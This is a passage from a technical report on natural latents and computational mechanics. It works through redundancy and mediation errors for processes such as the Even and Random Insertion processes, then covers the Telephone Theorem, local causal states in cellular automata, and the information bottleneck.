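Gács and Körner's measure is very sensitive to rare events. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that a few lines with tiny probability can join many large components that would otherwise be separate, which drops the measure to zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts this with Wyner's measure, which changes continuously with the probabilities. The post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent.

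Whether noise eliminates the redund between a process's past and future depends on where the noise enters. Suppose the alternating sequence 0101... repeats a symbol one time in a hundred, then alternates from there. The past no longer determines the next symbol. All four pairs of last and next symbol are possible, so the graph linking pasts to their possible futures has a single component. The largest redund falls from 1 bit to zero, although past and future still share 0.919 bits of mutual information.

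Now suppose that the underlying alternation never slips, but each symbol independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A single symbol may indicate the wrong phase, but most symbols are correct, so the infinite past and the infinite future each determine it. Once we know the phase, the errors before the cut don't help predict the errors after it. The phase is therefore still an exact natural latent of 1 bit. The machine test gives the same result, because each phase can follow only the other.

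The coin drawer from the start of the report works in the same way. If the chosen coin has infinitely many past and future flips, the past and the future each identify it with certainty. The coin's identity is then an exact natural latent, whereas over two batches of 500 flips it is only an approximate one.

### The Random Insertion Process

Past and future can also have a fact exactly in common that explains only part of the information they share. For example, the output of the Random Insertion Process consists of three kinds of block, 11, 001 and 011, and the middle symbol of a three-symbol block is the inserted bit.

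There are three predictive states, which this section calls Start (a new block is about to begin), Insert (the inserted bit is next) and Close (the closing 1 is next). The four retrodictive states depend on how the future begins. When both random bits are fair, the joint probabilities are:

| | Odd number of 1s | Even number of 1s, at least two | A 0, then an odd number of 1s | A 0, then an even number of 1s or none |
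|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Insert | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Close | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities come from Ellison and colleagues, and the descriptions of the futures follow from the list of blocks. For instance, a future that follows Close begins with the closing 1. Any further 1s before the next 0 come in complete copies of the block 11, so the number of 1s before that 0 is odd.

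The graph has two components. The state Close connects only to futures that begin with an odd number of 1s, and the other two predictive states connect to the other three kinds of future. The past and the future can therefore each be used to determine whether the closing 1 of a block comes next. This happens 40% of the time, so the yes-or-no variable has an entropy of 0.971 bits. It is the largest redund, so its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information of past and future.

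Past and future share 1.2464 bits in total, and the yes-or-no fact accounts for only part of this. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes the general split of mutual information into a part that goes through the common variable and a part that remains once we know it. Here the remaining part arises when the answer is no, which happens 60% of the time. Start is then twice as likely as Insert, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the state. Half of the time, the future begins with a 0 and settles which state it was. Otherwise it begins with an even number of 1s, and the odds are still two to one. The future therefore removes 0.459 bits on average when the answer is no, so the remaining part is 60% of that, or 0.2755 bits.

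The process has no natural latent, and the two obvious candidates fail in opposite ways:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the closing 1 comes next | 0.2755 bits | 0 |
| The predictive causal state | 0 | 0.2755 bits |

The two errors are equal only because the bits are fair. If the inserted bit is 0 only 20% of the time, for example, the mediation error of the yes-or-no fact is 0.194 bits and the redundancy error of the causal state is 0.357 bits.

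The process also lets us check the claim that forward and reverse crypticity vanish together. Let p be the probability that the first bit of a block is 0, and q the probability that the inserted bit is 0. Ellison and colleagues vary p and q from 0 to 1, and they describe part of the border of this range as "semi-cryptic" and irreversible. At p = 1, their general formulas give a forward crypticity of zero and a reverse crypticity of H(q)/3, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The reverse crypticity is then a third of a bit at q = 1/2, which would contradict the theorem if the formulas were right there.

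The formulas assume four retrodictive states, but the process has only three at p = 1. Every block then starts with a 0, so the output repeats the pattern 0, random bit, 1. Because Start always emits a 0, a future that begins with an even number of 1s can follow only Insert. A future that begins with a 0 and then an odd number of 1s can also follow only Insert. Both kinds of future give the same probabilities for every past, so they are the same retrodictive state by definition. The three retrodictive states match the three predictive states one to one, and both crypticities are zero. C, C- and E are all 1.585 bits, and the natural latent is the position within the block.

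The same thing happens at q = 1, where the inserted bit is always 0 and the only blocks are 001 and 11. Futures that begin with a positive even number of 1s merge with futures that begin with a 0 followed by an even number of 1s (possibly zero), because both can follow only Start.

The machine test gives the same two edges. In the general machine, Start and Insert can both emit a 1 and move to Close, so Close has two incoming arrows with the same symbol. Setting p = 1 removes the arrow from Start, and setting q = 1 removes the one from Insert. Either change makes the machine co-unifilar, even though the output still contains random bits.

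## What happens with more than two stretches of time, or with gaps between them?

The Even Process has an exact natural latent over its past and future when the future immediately follows the past. If we hide a single symbol between them, the process no longer has one.

### Hiding one symbol

Suppose an observer sees everything before the cut, misses the next symbol, and sees everything after that. Let S0 be the causal state at the cut and S1 the state one step later. The past still determines S0. The observed future, which now starts one step later, determines S1 and gives no further information about S0 once S1 is known. The redundancy error of S0 is therefore H(S0 | S1).

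With the two arrows out of state A equally likely, three pairs of states can occur, and each has probability one third:

| | S1 = A | S1 = B |
|---|---|---|
| S0 = A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| S0 = B | 1/3 | 0 |

These are the same probabilities as for the Golden Mean Process without a gap. The redundancy error therefore rises from 0 to 0.667 bits, and the information that past and future share falls from 0.918 to 0.252 bits.

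The two processes match because the Even machine always moves from state B to state A, so its states form a Golden Mean sequence if we write 1 for A and 0 for B. When the symbol is hidden, the past and future are connected only through two consecutive terms of that sequence.

No other variable is an exact natural latent across the gap either. State A can lead to either A or B, so the graph linking S0 to S1 has a single component, as in the Golden Mean Process. Every redund is therefore constant and explains none of the 0.252 bits.

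### Longer gaps

The transition matrix T lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Its k-th power gives the probabilities for k steps, which is what we need for a gap of k hidden symbols:

| Starting state | A after 1 step | A after 2 steps | A after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

For a gap of two symbols, the state after the gap has 0.918 bits of entropy. If S0 is A, 0.811 bits of that uncertainty remain, and if S0 is B, a full bit remains. The average is 2/3 × 0.811 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.874 bits, so past and future share 0.044 bits. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

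| Hidden symbols | Shared information (bits) | Redundancy error of S0 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.916 |

The probability of finding the process in A approaches 2/3 from either starting state. The difference between the probabilities for the two starting states halves with every step, and when that difference is small, the shared information is proportional to its square. Each extra hidden symbol therefore removes about three quarters of the remaining shared information.

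Ball, Diakonova and MacKay studied this quantity for general processes in *Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information* (2010). Their persistent mutual information is the information that a system's history up to now shares with its behaviour from some later time onwards. With no gap, it equals the excess entropy. They note that one can calculate it from the predictive causal state at the start of the gap and the retrodictive causal state at the end. In the Even Process, the retrodictive state at the end of the gap matches the predictive state there, so powers of T are enough.

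### When the observer can see the gap

Hiding a symbol is different from letting the observer see it but not counting it as part of the past or future. Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, measure the information that past and future share beyond what the block between them reveals. They call it elusive information:

I(past; future | block between them)

In the Even Process, if the symbol between past and future is a 0, the states on both sides of it are A, so past and future share no further information. If the symbol is a 1, the two states must be different, and A followed by B is as likely as B followed by A. Knowing either state then determines the other, so past and future share 1 bit. A 1 occurs two thirds of the time, so the elusive information is 0.667 bits, compared with the 0.252 bits they share when the symbol is hidden. They share more when the symbol is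 known because an observer needs it to work out how the two states are related.

The Golden Mean Process behaves in the opposite way. Past and future are independent if the observer sees the symbol in the gap, since that symbol fixes the state, but they share 0.044 bits of information if the observer doesn't see it.

Ara and colleagues state that elusive information never rises as the block gets longer, and that it reaches zero exactly when the block is at least as long as the process's memory. The Golden Mean Process has a memory of one symbol, but the Even Process has unlimited memory, so its elusive information is never zero. It is 0.459 bits for a block of two symbols and 0.230 bits for a block of four. Ara and colleagues conclude that for such a process, statistics of symbol blocks aren't enough, and one has to build a model with states.

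### Three adjacent blocks

Cutting the sequence in two places gives a first block, a middle block of any finite length, and a last block.

The Even Process has no exact natural latent over these three blocks. A redund over all three is also a redund over the first and last blocks, which are at least one symbol apart. The state at each cut mediates between those two blocks, so the redund is a function of each of these states. State A can lead to both A and B after any number of steps, so the redund is constant by the same argument as before. A constant mediates only if the blocks are independent, and they aren't, because a 1 follows a 1 with probability 3/4, while the overall frequency of 1s is 2/3.

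When the middle block is a single symbol, the obvious candidates have these errors:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Largest redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1.170 | 0 |
| The state at the first cut | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The states at both cuts | 0 | 0.667 |

Given the states at both cuts, the three blocks are independent, but no single block determines both states. The first block determines the state at the first cut but not the second, and the last block determines the state at the second cut but not the first. When the middle symbol is a 1, it doesn't determine the pair of states.

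Wentworth's earlier definition of redundancy is looser and would accept this pair. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of his work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), describes this definition. One repeatedly picks a part at random and redraws it from its probability distribution given all the other parts. Whatever information remains after this resampling counts as redundant, so it only needs to be present in two parts.

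The states at both cuts survive, because any two of the three blocks determine them. For instance, the middle and last blocks together give the state at the second cut, and working backwards from there through the middle block gives the state at the first.

The same is true for any number of blocks, but the latent grows with each new cut. If the middle blocks are single symbols, each one adds 0.667 bits. The latent becomes a list of separate facts, each about one cut, rather than one fact that all the blocks share. Chan and colleagues make a related criticism, that the looser definition admits too much. Their appendix *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* describes a system with two copies of each of many unrelated variables. All of its information counts as redundant, although no fact appears in more than two places.

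### What stays redundant across many blocks

A fact can be redundant over many widely separated blocks only if it is a property of the process's state that never changes. For processes with finitely many causal states, we can say exactly what these properties are.

Suppose first that the process can get from any state to any other. Let d be the largest whole number that divides the length of every loop in the machine's diagram. If d is 1, every state can lead to every other across any long enough gap. Any redund across such a gap is constant, by the argument for one hidden symbol. The Even Process and the Golden Mean Process both have d = 1, because state A in each has an arrow back to itself.

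If d is greater than 1, the states fall into d groups that the process visits in a fixed order, and the current group is called the phase. The past determines the phase because it determines the state. The future determines it too, even after a gap, because an observer who keeps reading can identify the current state with growing certainty and count back. The phase changes at every step, but anyone who knows how much time has passed can convert it to the phase at a fixed reference time, which does not change. Across a long enough gap, every redund is a function of the phase. As the gap grows, the shared information falls towards log₂ d bits.

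For example, in the version of the Random Insertion Process where every block is a 0, a random bit and a 1, any three symbols in a row determine the position within the block, because the strings that start at the 0 (001 and 011), at the random bit (010 and 110) and at the 1 (100 and 101) are all different. The random bits are also independent of one another, so the position is an exact natural latent over any number of stretches of three or more symbols, with or without gaps between them.

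A process can also be a mixture, like the coin drawer, in which one random choice at the start decides which of several rules it follows forever. Such a process is non-ergodic, meaning a single run doesn't show everything the process can do. The coin's identity is an exact natural latent over the infinite past and future, but with three or more blocks the middle ones are finite, so they identify the coin only approximately.

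Ball and colleagues give the example of a magnet that settles into one direction of magnetization and keeps it. They point out that one long record of a single magnet can't show that it could have settled into another direction, so one has to observe many magnets. If component i of a mixture has probability p_i and period d_i, the information that survives any gap is:

−Σ p_i log₂ p_i + Σ p_i log₂ d_i

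The first sum is the uncertainty about which component the process is in, and the second is the average uncertainty about its phase. Their total agrees with the formula in Ball and colleagues, who take the entropy of the choice among parts of the dynamics that don't mix with one another and count each phase as a separate part.

A causal state usually combines permanent information with information that fades. Suppose we insert the marker symbol 2 after every symbol of the Even Process. The causal state then records whether a marker comes next, which is 1 bit, and the parity of the current run of 1s, which is 0.918 bits. With no gap, past and future share all 1.918 bits. Hiding two symbols between them, one of which is a marker, reduces this to 1.252 bits, and hiding four reduces it to 1.044 bits. Only the 1 bit about the markers survives a very long gap. An optimal predictor has to store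 both kinds of information, because both affect the next few symbols. Information about a regime that lasts for a million steps also fades eventually, although it is nearly permanent over shorter periods.

### Measuring what lasts in a chaotic system

Ball and colleagues tested these ideas on the logistic map, a formula that produces each number in a sequence from the one before:

x(next) = λ × x × (1 − x)

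Depending on the constant λ, the sequence either settles into a repeating cycle or becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value grow large. The researchers ran the map for at least 100,000 steps to let it settle, then estimated the mutual information between values 100,000 steps apart, using 5,000 pairs for each λ.

Where the map's values repeat, the measured information was the logarithm of the period, so it rose by 1 bit each time an increase in λ doubled the period. For larger λ, the sequence can be chaotic and still move between separate bands of values in a fixed order. The information then depended mostly on the number of bands. In a more detailed run, with a million steps between values, it fell as sixteen bands merged into eight, then four, then two at λ just under 3.68. Some measurements were higher than the number of bands would suggest, which the researchers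 attribute to finer periodic structure inside the bands and to correlations that had not yet died out.

At λ = 4 the map is fully chaotic, and no information survives a long gap, although the excess entropy is positive. This loss depends on limited measurement, because the map has no randomness and someone who knew a value exactly could calculate every later one. Ball and colleagues assume that the observer measures values only to finite precision. The map magnifies the digits the observer missed until they determine everything the observer can see.

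### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth proved a more general result about what information survives over long distances or times. He wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that this result had been the main foundation of his mathematics of natural abstraction for about a year and a half.

The theorem is about a Markov chain, a series of variables M0 → M1 → M2 → ... in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the game, M0 is the original message and Mn is what the n-th player hears. The theorem describes what we can learn about M0 from Mn when n is large.

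The information that Mn gives about M0 never increases from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero. If it starts out finite, it therefore approaches a limit, so late steps in the chain lose almost nothing.

The rest of the theorem describes a step that loses nothing at all. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves this part for variables with finitely many values. Mn and Mn+1 give the same amount of information about M0 if and only if there are functions f and g such that:

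- f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) with probability 1
- f(Mn) gives the same probabilities for M0 as Mn does, and g(Mn+1) gives the same probabilities for M0 as Mn+1 does

A conserved quantity carries all the surviving information about M0. If the step from Mn to Mn+1 loses none of that information, both variables give the same amount. Because of the Markov chain, Mn+1 adds nothing about M0 once Mn is known, so Mn must also add nothing once Mn+1 is known. Any two values of Mn and Mn+1 that can occur together must therefore give the same probabilities for M0. We can take f and g to be those probabilities, so f(Mn) = P(M0 | Mn) and g(Mn+1) = P(M0 | Mn+1).

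This function groups the values of Mn by the odds they give for M0, just as retrodictive causal states group futures by the odds they give for the past. For the states of the Even Process with the symbols hidden, it gives the probability that S0 was A:

| Steps after the cut | If the state is now A | If the state is now B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 3/4 |

Both columns approach 2/3, so in the limit the function is constant and no information remains.

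Under the theorem, some information can be lost while the rest is kept perfectly. Suppose the friend who writes down a coin flip wrongly one time in ten then makes perfect copies of the note. The copies keep the note's 0.53 bits of information about the coin forever. The note's content is a natural latent over the copies, but not over the coin and the copies together, because the coin doesn't determine what the friend wrote.

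A quantity may also be conserved only in the limit. In an example from Wentworth's post, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has a small independent error, so no piece has exactly the same length as the one it copies. But the average length changes less in each generation, because the errors cancel out over more pieces. If each cut has a standard error of σ, the average in the limit matches the original length with a standard error of σ. The average carries the surviving information about the original length, although it is never exactly equal in two successive generations.

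The formal version by Chan and colleagues covers this case. Under their theorem, the functions converge in probability to a limit, whether the variables are discrete or have probability densities. They warn against reading more into the theorem, which does not show, for instance, that the surviving summary is small, because it also holds for a chain that preserves everything.

A reader raised another limit in a comment under Wentworth's post. The theorem keeps M0 fixed and moves the observer further away, so it describes what we can learn about one particular thing from distant variables. It does not show which facts about a nearby thing are enough to predict everything far away.

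### Energy in a box of gas

Wentworth applies the theorem to a sealed box of gas. Each Mn is the positions and velocities of all the molecules at one of a series of moments. These form a Markov chain, because earlier states affect later ones only through the states in between. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify small uncertainties. Wentworth argues that information lasts only in quantities that do not change, namely the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

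This argument assumes that the box exchanges no energy with its surroundings. It also needs some source of uncertainty for the collisions to amplify, since exact classical motion would preserve every detail of the starting state. Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty for this. Finally, the argument assumes that the gas has no other conserved quantities. Wentworth does not prove this, and he says that any others would have to go on the list.

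The theorem also requires the starting information to be finite, but an exact energy value would contain infinitely many bits. Ball and colleagues studied this issue in the standard map, a simple model with one position and one momentum. They predict that, in the limit where the model conserves energy, the information shared across a long gap grows by a third of a bit each time the measurement resolution doubles. An observer who measures energy to a fixed precision therefore gets a finite amount of information.

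Under these assumptions, energy is approximately a natural latent over many widely separated moments. The state of the gas at any one moment determines its energy, and once we know the energy, the details at one moment hardly help to predict the details at another. This still holds if we add a third moment or lengthen the gap, because the energy is the same at every moment. The parity in the Even Process, by contrast, is specific to one cut and changes as the process runs. Energy isn't enough for moments very close together. Predicting where the molecules will be a nanosecond from now requires their positions and velocities. A causal state includes this kind of information, but it soon stops being useful for prediction.

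Real boxes leak heat, so even energy is eventually lost. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to argue that most useful concepts can't be found in the infinite limit. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but it makes no difference in another galaxy or at the heat death of the universe. They suggest studying plateaus, stretches of the chain where the information about M0 hardly falls. In the box of gas, a plateau would start once the collisions have scrambled the molecules and last until a significant amount of heat has escaped.

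## What happens in systems spread out in space?

Each process so far has been a single sequence of symbols. In the weather or an ocean current, many places change at once and affect one another. For such systems, Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, defines causal states for single points, using the fact that influence takes time to travel. We could also treat the whole configuration at each moment as one symbol and look for causal states as before, but he points out that a large system almost never repeats a configuration, so no realistic amount of data would reveal them.

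### Light cones and local causal states

The past light cone of a point is everything that could have influenced it, given the maximum speed at which influences travel. Its future light cone is everything it could influence. Shalizi borrowed the term from relativity as an analogy. By convention, the point itself belongs to its past cone.

In a row of cells, each cell might affect only itself and its two neighbours at the next step. The past cone of a cell then contains the cell itself, three cells one step earlier, five two steps earlier, and so on. The future cone contains three cells one step later, five two steps later, and so on.

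Two past cones are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the contents of the future cone. The local causal state at a point is the equivalence class of its past cone. Shalizi proved that the past and future cones are independent given the local causal state, and that this state is the smallest summary of the past cone with this property.

If we take the two cones as the parts, the local causal state therefore meets the same two natural-latent conditions as an ordinary causal state. Its redundancy error on the future cone is a local version of crypticity:

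H(S | future cone) = H(S) − I(past cone; future cone)

Here S is the local causal state.

### Do the states of neighbouring points add up?

Shalizi also argues that the local states in a connected patch determine the causal state of the whole patch, which is defined by the patch's combined past and future cones. All the local states at one moment would then be enough to predict the future of the entire system as well as possible.

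This does not hold in general. One counterexample is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. Under rule 90, one of the 256 numbered rules of this kind, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose that fair coin flips set the starting row. A cell's past cone contains no other cell of the current row. Each of the three cells in the next row of its future cone also depends on a current cell outside the past cone, and that outside cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The past cone therefore gives no information about the future cone, and every point has the same local causal state. Yet any three neighbouring cells together determine the next value of the middle one, so the patch has predictive information that its local states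 lack.

Shalizi's proof uses a diagram of influences in which every effect of a point's past cone on its future cone passes through its local state. The diagram leaves out information in the past cone that helps prediction only when combined with something outside that cone. A local state discards such information, and no collection of local states can recover it.

### A regular background with moving defects

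In *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018), Rupe and Crutchfield used local causal states to find patterns in cellular automata. One of their main examples is rule 54, in which a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays the same.

From a random start, much of the row settles into a repeating background, which Rupe and Crutchfield call a domain:

| Step | Row |
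|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 0001 0001 |
| 1 | 1011 1011 1011 |
| 2 | 0100 0100 0100 |
| 3 | 1110 1110 1110 |
| 4 | 0001 0001 0001 |

Rows made of 0001 alternate with rows made of 1110, and the pattern repeats every four cells and every four steps. Rupe and Crutchfield estimated the local causal states from the simulated cells, without using the rule. They found eight states in this repeating background, one for each position in the two kinds of row.

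A domain is a region where the pattern of local causal states repeats under shifts in space and time. A coherent structure is a small region of other states, surrounded by a domain, that persists from one step to the next. Rule 54 has four kinds of coherent structure. The α is large and stays in place, the γ+ moves right, the γ− moves left, and the β forms when a γ+ and a γ− collide. An older method that works from the rule itself found the same domain and largely the same structures.

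The α and β are visible in the raw cells, but the γs are hard to see because each is only a slip in the phase of the background. Here is a γ+, worked out from the rule:

| Step | Background to its left | Background to its right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ...000100010 | 11101110... |
| 1 | ...1011101110 | 0010001... |
| 2 | ...01000100010 | 111011... |

The boundary moves one cell to the right at each step. Both sides follow the same cycle, but when one side is in a 0001 row, the other is in a 1110 row.

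### Which of these patterns is a natural latent?

Rupe and Crutchfield do not discuss natural latents, so what follows applies the definitions to their example.

Suppose a row contains only background and we don't know its phase. If the eight possible phases are equally likely, the phase has 3 bits of entropy. Let the parts be separate patches of at least three neighbouring cells. The three-cell strings in a 0001 row are 000, 001, 010 and 100, and those in a 1110 row are 111, 110, 101 and 011. All eight are different, so any patch identifies the phase. The phase in turn determines every cell, so the patches share nothing else. The phase is therefore an exact natural latent over any number of patches, including patches at different times.

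The local causal state of a background cell is also an exact natural latent over its two cones. The three neighbouring cells in the next row of the future cone are enough to determine the state.

The position of a defect is much less redundant. Suppose a row of 1,200 cells contains one γ+, equally likely to be anywhere, and we divide the row into three patches of 400. The patch with the γ+ shows exactly where it is. Either of the other patches shows the local phase, which limits the γ+ to one position in every four and leaves about 200 possible positions, or 7.6 bits of uncertainty. The γ+ is outside any given patch two thirds of the time, so the redundancy error is about 5.1 bits.

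The position becomes redundant if we choose different parts. A γ+ moves at a constant speed until it hits something, so we can work out from one sighting where it was shortly before and where it will be shortly after. Its path is therefore redundant over the patches of space and time it crosses before a collision, but not over other patches.

Defects also affect how much of the phase is redundant. If the 1s on one side of a γ+ are in a certain column, the 0s on the other side are in the next column to the right. A second γ+ changes the phase back. The eight phases therefore form four pairs, and crossing a γ+ never changes which pair the background belongs to. A γ− pairs the phases differently, so if both kinds may be present, only two groups of four phases remain. Here is how much every patch can still agree on when the number and positions of the defects are unknown:

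| Defects that may lie between patches | Information about the phase that all patches share |
|---|---|
| None | 3 bits |
| γ+ only | 2 bits |
| γ+ and γ− | 1 bit |

The shared part is no longer a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the patches. Two patches with no defect between them still agree on the full phase, so nearby patches share more than distant ones do. The whole row has no exact natural latent, because such a latent could contain only what all the patches share, and that doesn't account for the extra agreement between nearby patches.

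A background can also contain randomness. At each step in rule 18's background, every other cell is fixed at 0, and the cells between them are free to be 0 or 1. The fixed and free cells swap places at the next step. Rupe and Crutchfield found two local causal states, one for fixed cells and one for free cells, which form a checkerboard in space and time.

If the free cells are fair coin flips, the phase of the checkerboard is very nearly a natural latent over separate patches of one row. The patches are independent given the phase, and any 1 in a patch reveals the phase, so only a patch of all 0s leaves it undecided. A patch of 2n cells has n free ones, so its redundancy error is 2⁻ⁿ bits, which is 0.031 bits for ten cells and 0.001 bits for twenty. The same isn't true of patches close together in time, because the free cells in one row determine those in the next, and the phase doesn't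 include their values.

The defects in rule 18 wander left and right at random and destroy each other in pairs, so seeing one now gives only a rough idea of where it will be later. They are also harder to find, because removing the two background states leaves the defects along with other states that Rupe and Crutchfield could not yet explain.

The method also works on some more realistic systems. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that the structures local causal states identify in complex fluid flows agree well with those found by specialized geometric methods.

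### Do local causal states form a Markov field?

Shalizi proved that the local causal state at a point is independent of all earlier states in its past cone, given the states one step earlier. He also conjectured the stronger claim that the states form a Markov field in space and time, meaning that each state is independent of all the others given its immediate neighbours.

If the conjecture is true, local causal states form a Markov field, which would bring them closer to the theory of natural abstractions. Their distribution could be written as a Gibbs distribution, the kind statistical physics uses for systems in equilibrium, with an effective energy for each group of interacting neighbours. The states in a closed shell around a region would also mediate between the inside and the outside. A series of larger and larger shells would then form a Markov chain, so by the Telephone Theorem,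 any information about the inside that remained at great distances would have to be carried by conserved quantities.

This would not make the local causal states natural latents. A shell of states would be a mediator, but the Markov property does not guarantee that the shell's value can be recovered from one small part of the system.

Shalizi argued that the conjecture was plausible because the states in between should screen off the effects of any shared cause farther away. He admitted that this was "not really rigorous". In the systems that he and others had checked, all with discrete values on regular lattices, the states did form a Markov field.

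Later work has relied on the theorem about time. Goerg and Shalizi (2012), in *LICORS*, restate that the states are Markov even when the observed values are not. Rupe and Crutchfield (2020), in *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States*, use this property to make forecasts. They estimate how each state depends on the neighbouring states one step earlier, compute later states, and convert them into predicted observations.

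However, both the theorem and the conjecture fail in some systems, for the same reason that local states don't always add up. Consider a row of sites that all follow these rules:

1. At every step, each site tosses a fair coin.
2. One step later, the two neighbouring sites display the result.
3. One step after that, each site compares two of the displayed results. One is the result its left neighbour displayed from the site two places to the left, and the other is the result its right neighbour displayed from the site two places to the right. The site shows a mark if they differ.
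4. One step after that, the site shows the same mark again.

The local causal state of a site consists of its latest toss and its latest mark. The toss matters because the neighbours are about to display it, and the mark matters because the site is about to repeat it. The results the site is displaying for its neighbours are not part of the state, because each is about to be compared with a coin from outside the site's past cone, and knowing only one of two fair coins doesn't help to predict whether they differ.

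A new mark can't be predicted from the states one step earlier, because none of them includes either of the two coins being compared. But the states two steps earlier include both coins, so together they determine the mark. This contradicts the theorem. It also contradicts the conjecture, because the mark still depends on those earlier states even when all the site's immediate neighbours in space and time are known.

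In this example, the states form a Markov field if states two steps apart count as neighbours. The counterexample rules out the conjecture for immediate neighbours but leaves open whether the states of every system form a Markov field over some larger neighbourhood. It also doesn't cast doubt on the systems that Shalizi reports as checked. But in systems where information can be split between places so that neither half is useful alone, one has to check the Markov property before using it.

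## What if the conditions hold only approximately?

One percent of noise can be enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell state their main theorem with error terms to cover such cases.

### The approximate theorem

Let M be a latent whose mediation error over two parts is ε_med, and let R be a latent whose redundancy error on each part is at most ε_red. Then:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

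When both errors are zero, M determines R, which is the exact theorem. Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem in terms of mutual information, and in that language two inequalities are enough:

H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | X1)

I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X2)

The first splits the uncertainty about R into a part that knowing X1 would remove and a part that would remain, which is at most H(R | X1). The second holds because R can share more information with X1 than X2 does only if R contains information that X2 lacks, and R contains at most H(R | X2) bits of that. Combining them gives a slightly sharper bound, in which X1 and X2 have separate redundancy errors.

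Crypticity, χ, is the largest uncertainty about the causal state S+ that can remain once the value of an exact mediator between past and future is known. The sharper bound limits this uncertainty to χ bits, because S+ has a redundancy error of zero on the past and χ on the future. The retrodictive state S- is a mediator that reaches the limit, since H(S+ | S-) = χ.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a latent with small errors exists. Its errors are absolute, so an error of half a bit is small for a 100-bit latent but large for a one-bit latent. It also allows for error in mediation and redundancy but assumes that the two agents agree exactly about the parts.

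*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "determines" to mean that the conditional entropy is close to zero, and a footnote leaves open whether some function then gives the right value with high probability. For discrete variables, one does, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. But a high probability of guessing correctly doesn't guarantee a low conditional entropy. Someone might guess a latent correctly 99% of the time and still have a whole bit of uncertainty about it, if the remaining 1% of the probability is spread over a huge number of values.

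### Merging causal states

A cryptic causal state contains information that the future doesn't reveal. We can discard some of it by merging states, but the merged states predict less well. For any latent L that is a function of the past, the two errors are:

mediation error = E − I(L; future)

redundancy error on the future = H(L) − I(L; future)

Merging states never increases the redundancy error and never decreases the mediation error. Subtracting the mediation error from the redundancy error gives exactly H(L) − E. So for a given entropy H(L), both errors are smallest when L shares as much information as possible with the future. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proves a version of this for any number of parts, and concludes that the entropy of the latent determines the trade-off between the two errors.

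The Golden Mean Process has only two states, so merging them leaves a constant. At p = 1/2, keeping both states has a redundancy error of 0.667 bits and the constant has a mediation error of 0.252 bits, so the constant has the smaller total error. Below p ≈ 0.27, keeping both states has the smaller total error, because 0s are common enough that the future is good evidence about the state.

With three states, it matters which ones we merge. Here are the options for the Random Insertion Process with fair bits:

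| States merged | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0 |
| Start and Insert | 0 | 0.276 |
| Insert and Close | 0.276 | 0.551 |
| Start and Close | 0.276 | 0.800 |
| All three | 0 | 1.246 |

Start and Insert are the only two states that can be mistaken for each other when inferring the state from the future, so merging them removes all the redundancy error. Merging either with Close makes prediction worse and leaves the redundancy error unchanged.

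### The information bottleneck

A merger can also be random. A latent might record that the last symbol was 0 on some occasions and record nothing on others. In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck, a method for finding the best summary of this more general kind. Applied to a process, it chooses a latent L, built from the past, to minimize:

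I(past; L) − β × I(L; future)

The constant β sets how many bits of storage one bit of prediction is worth. In 2010, Susanne Still, Crutchfield and Ellison applied the method to processes and showed that the best summary becomes the causal states as the limit on storage loosens. Tighter limits give a series of coarser approximations, and abrupt changes along the series mark different scales of structure in the process.

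The bottleneck minimizes L's redundancy error plus β − 1 times its mediation error. For a random latent, we can use the weaker redundancy condition, whose error is the information about L that the past adds to what the future provides. This error is I(L; past | future), which equals I(past; L) − I(L; future), and substituting it into the bottleneck formula gives the weighted sum. At β = 2 the two errors count equally. At β = 1 the mediation error has no weight, and at β = 1 or less a constant latent is optimal.

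In the Golden Mean Process with p = 1/2, the constant latent stays best until β reaches log 3 / log 1.5, or about 2.71. Mediation errors therefore have to count about 1.7 times as much as redundancy errors before a latent that remembers anything does better. Above that point, the best latent is a signal that occurs only in state B, and only some of the time. As β rises, the signal occurs more often in state B, and in the limit it always occurs there, which makes it the causal state.

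### A coin flipped in two batches

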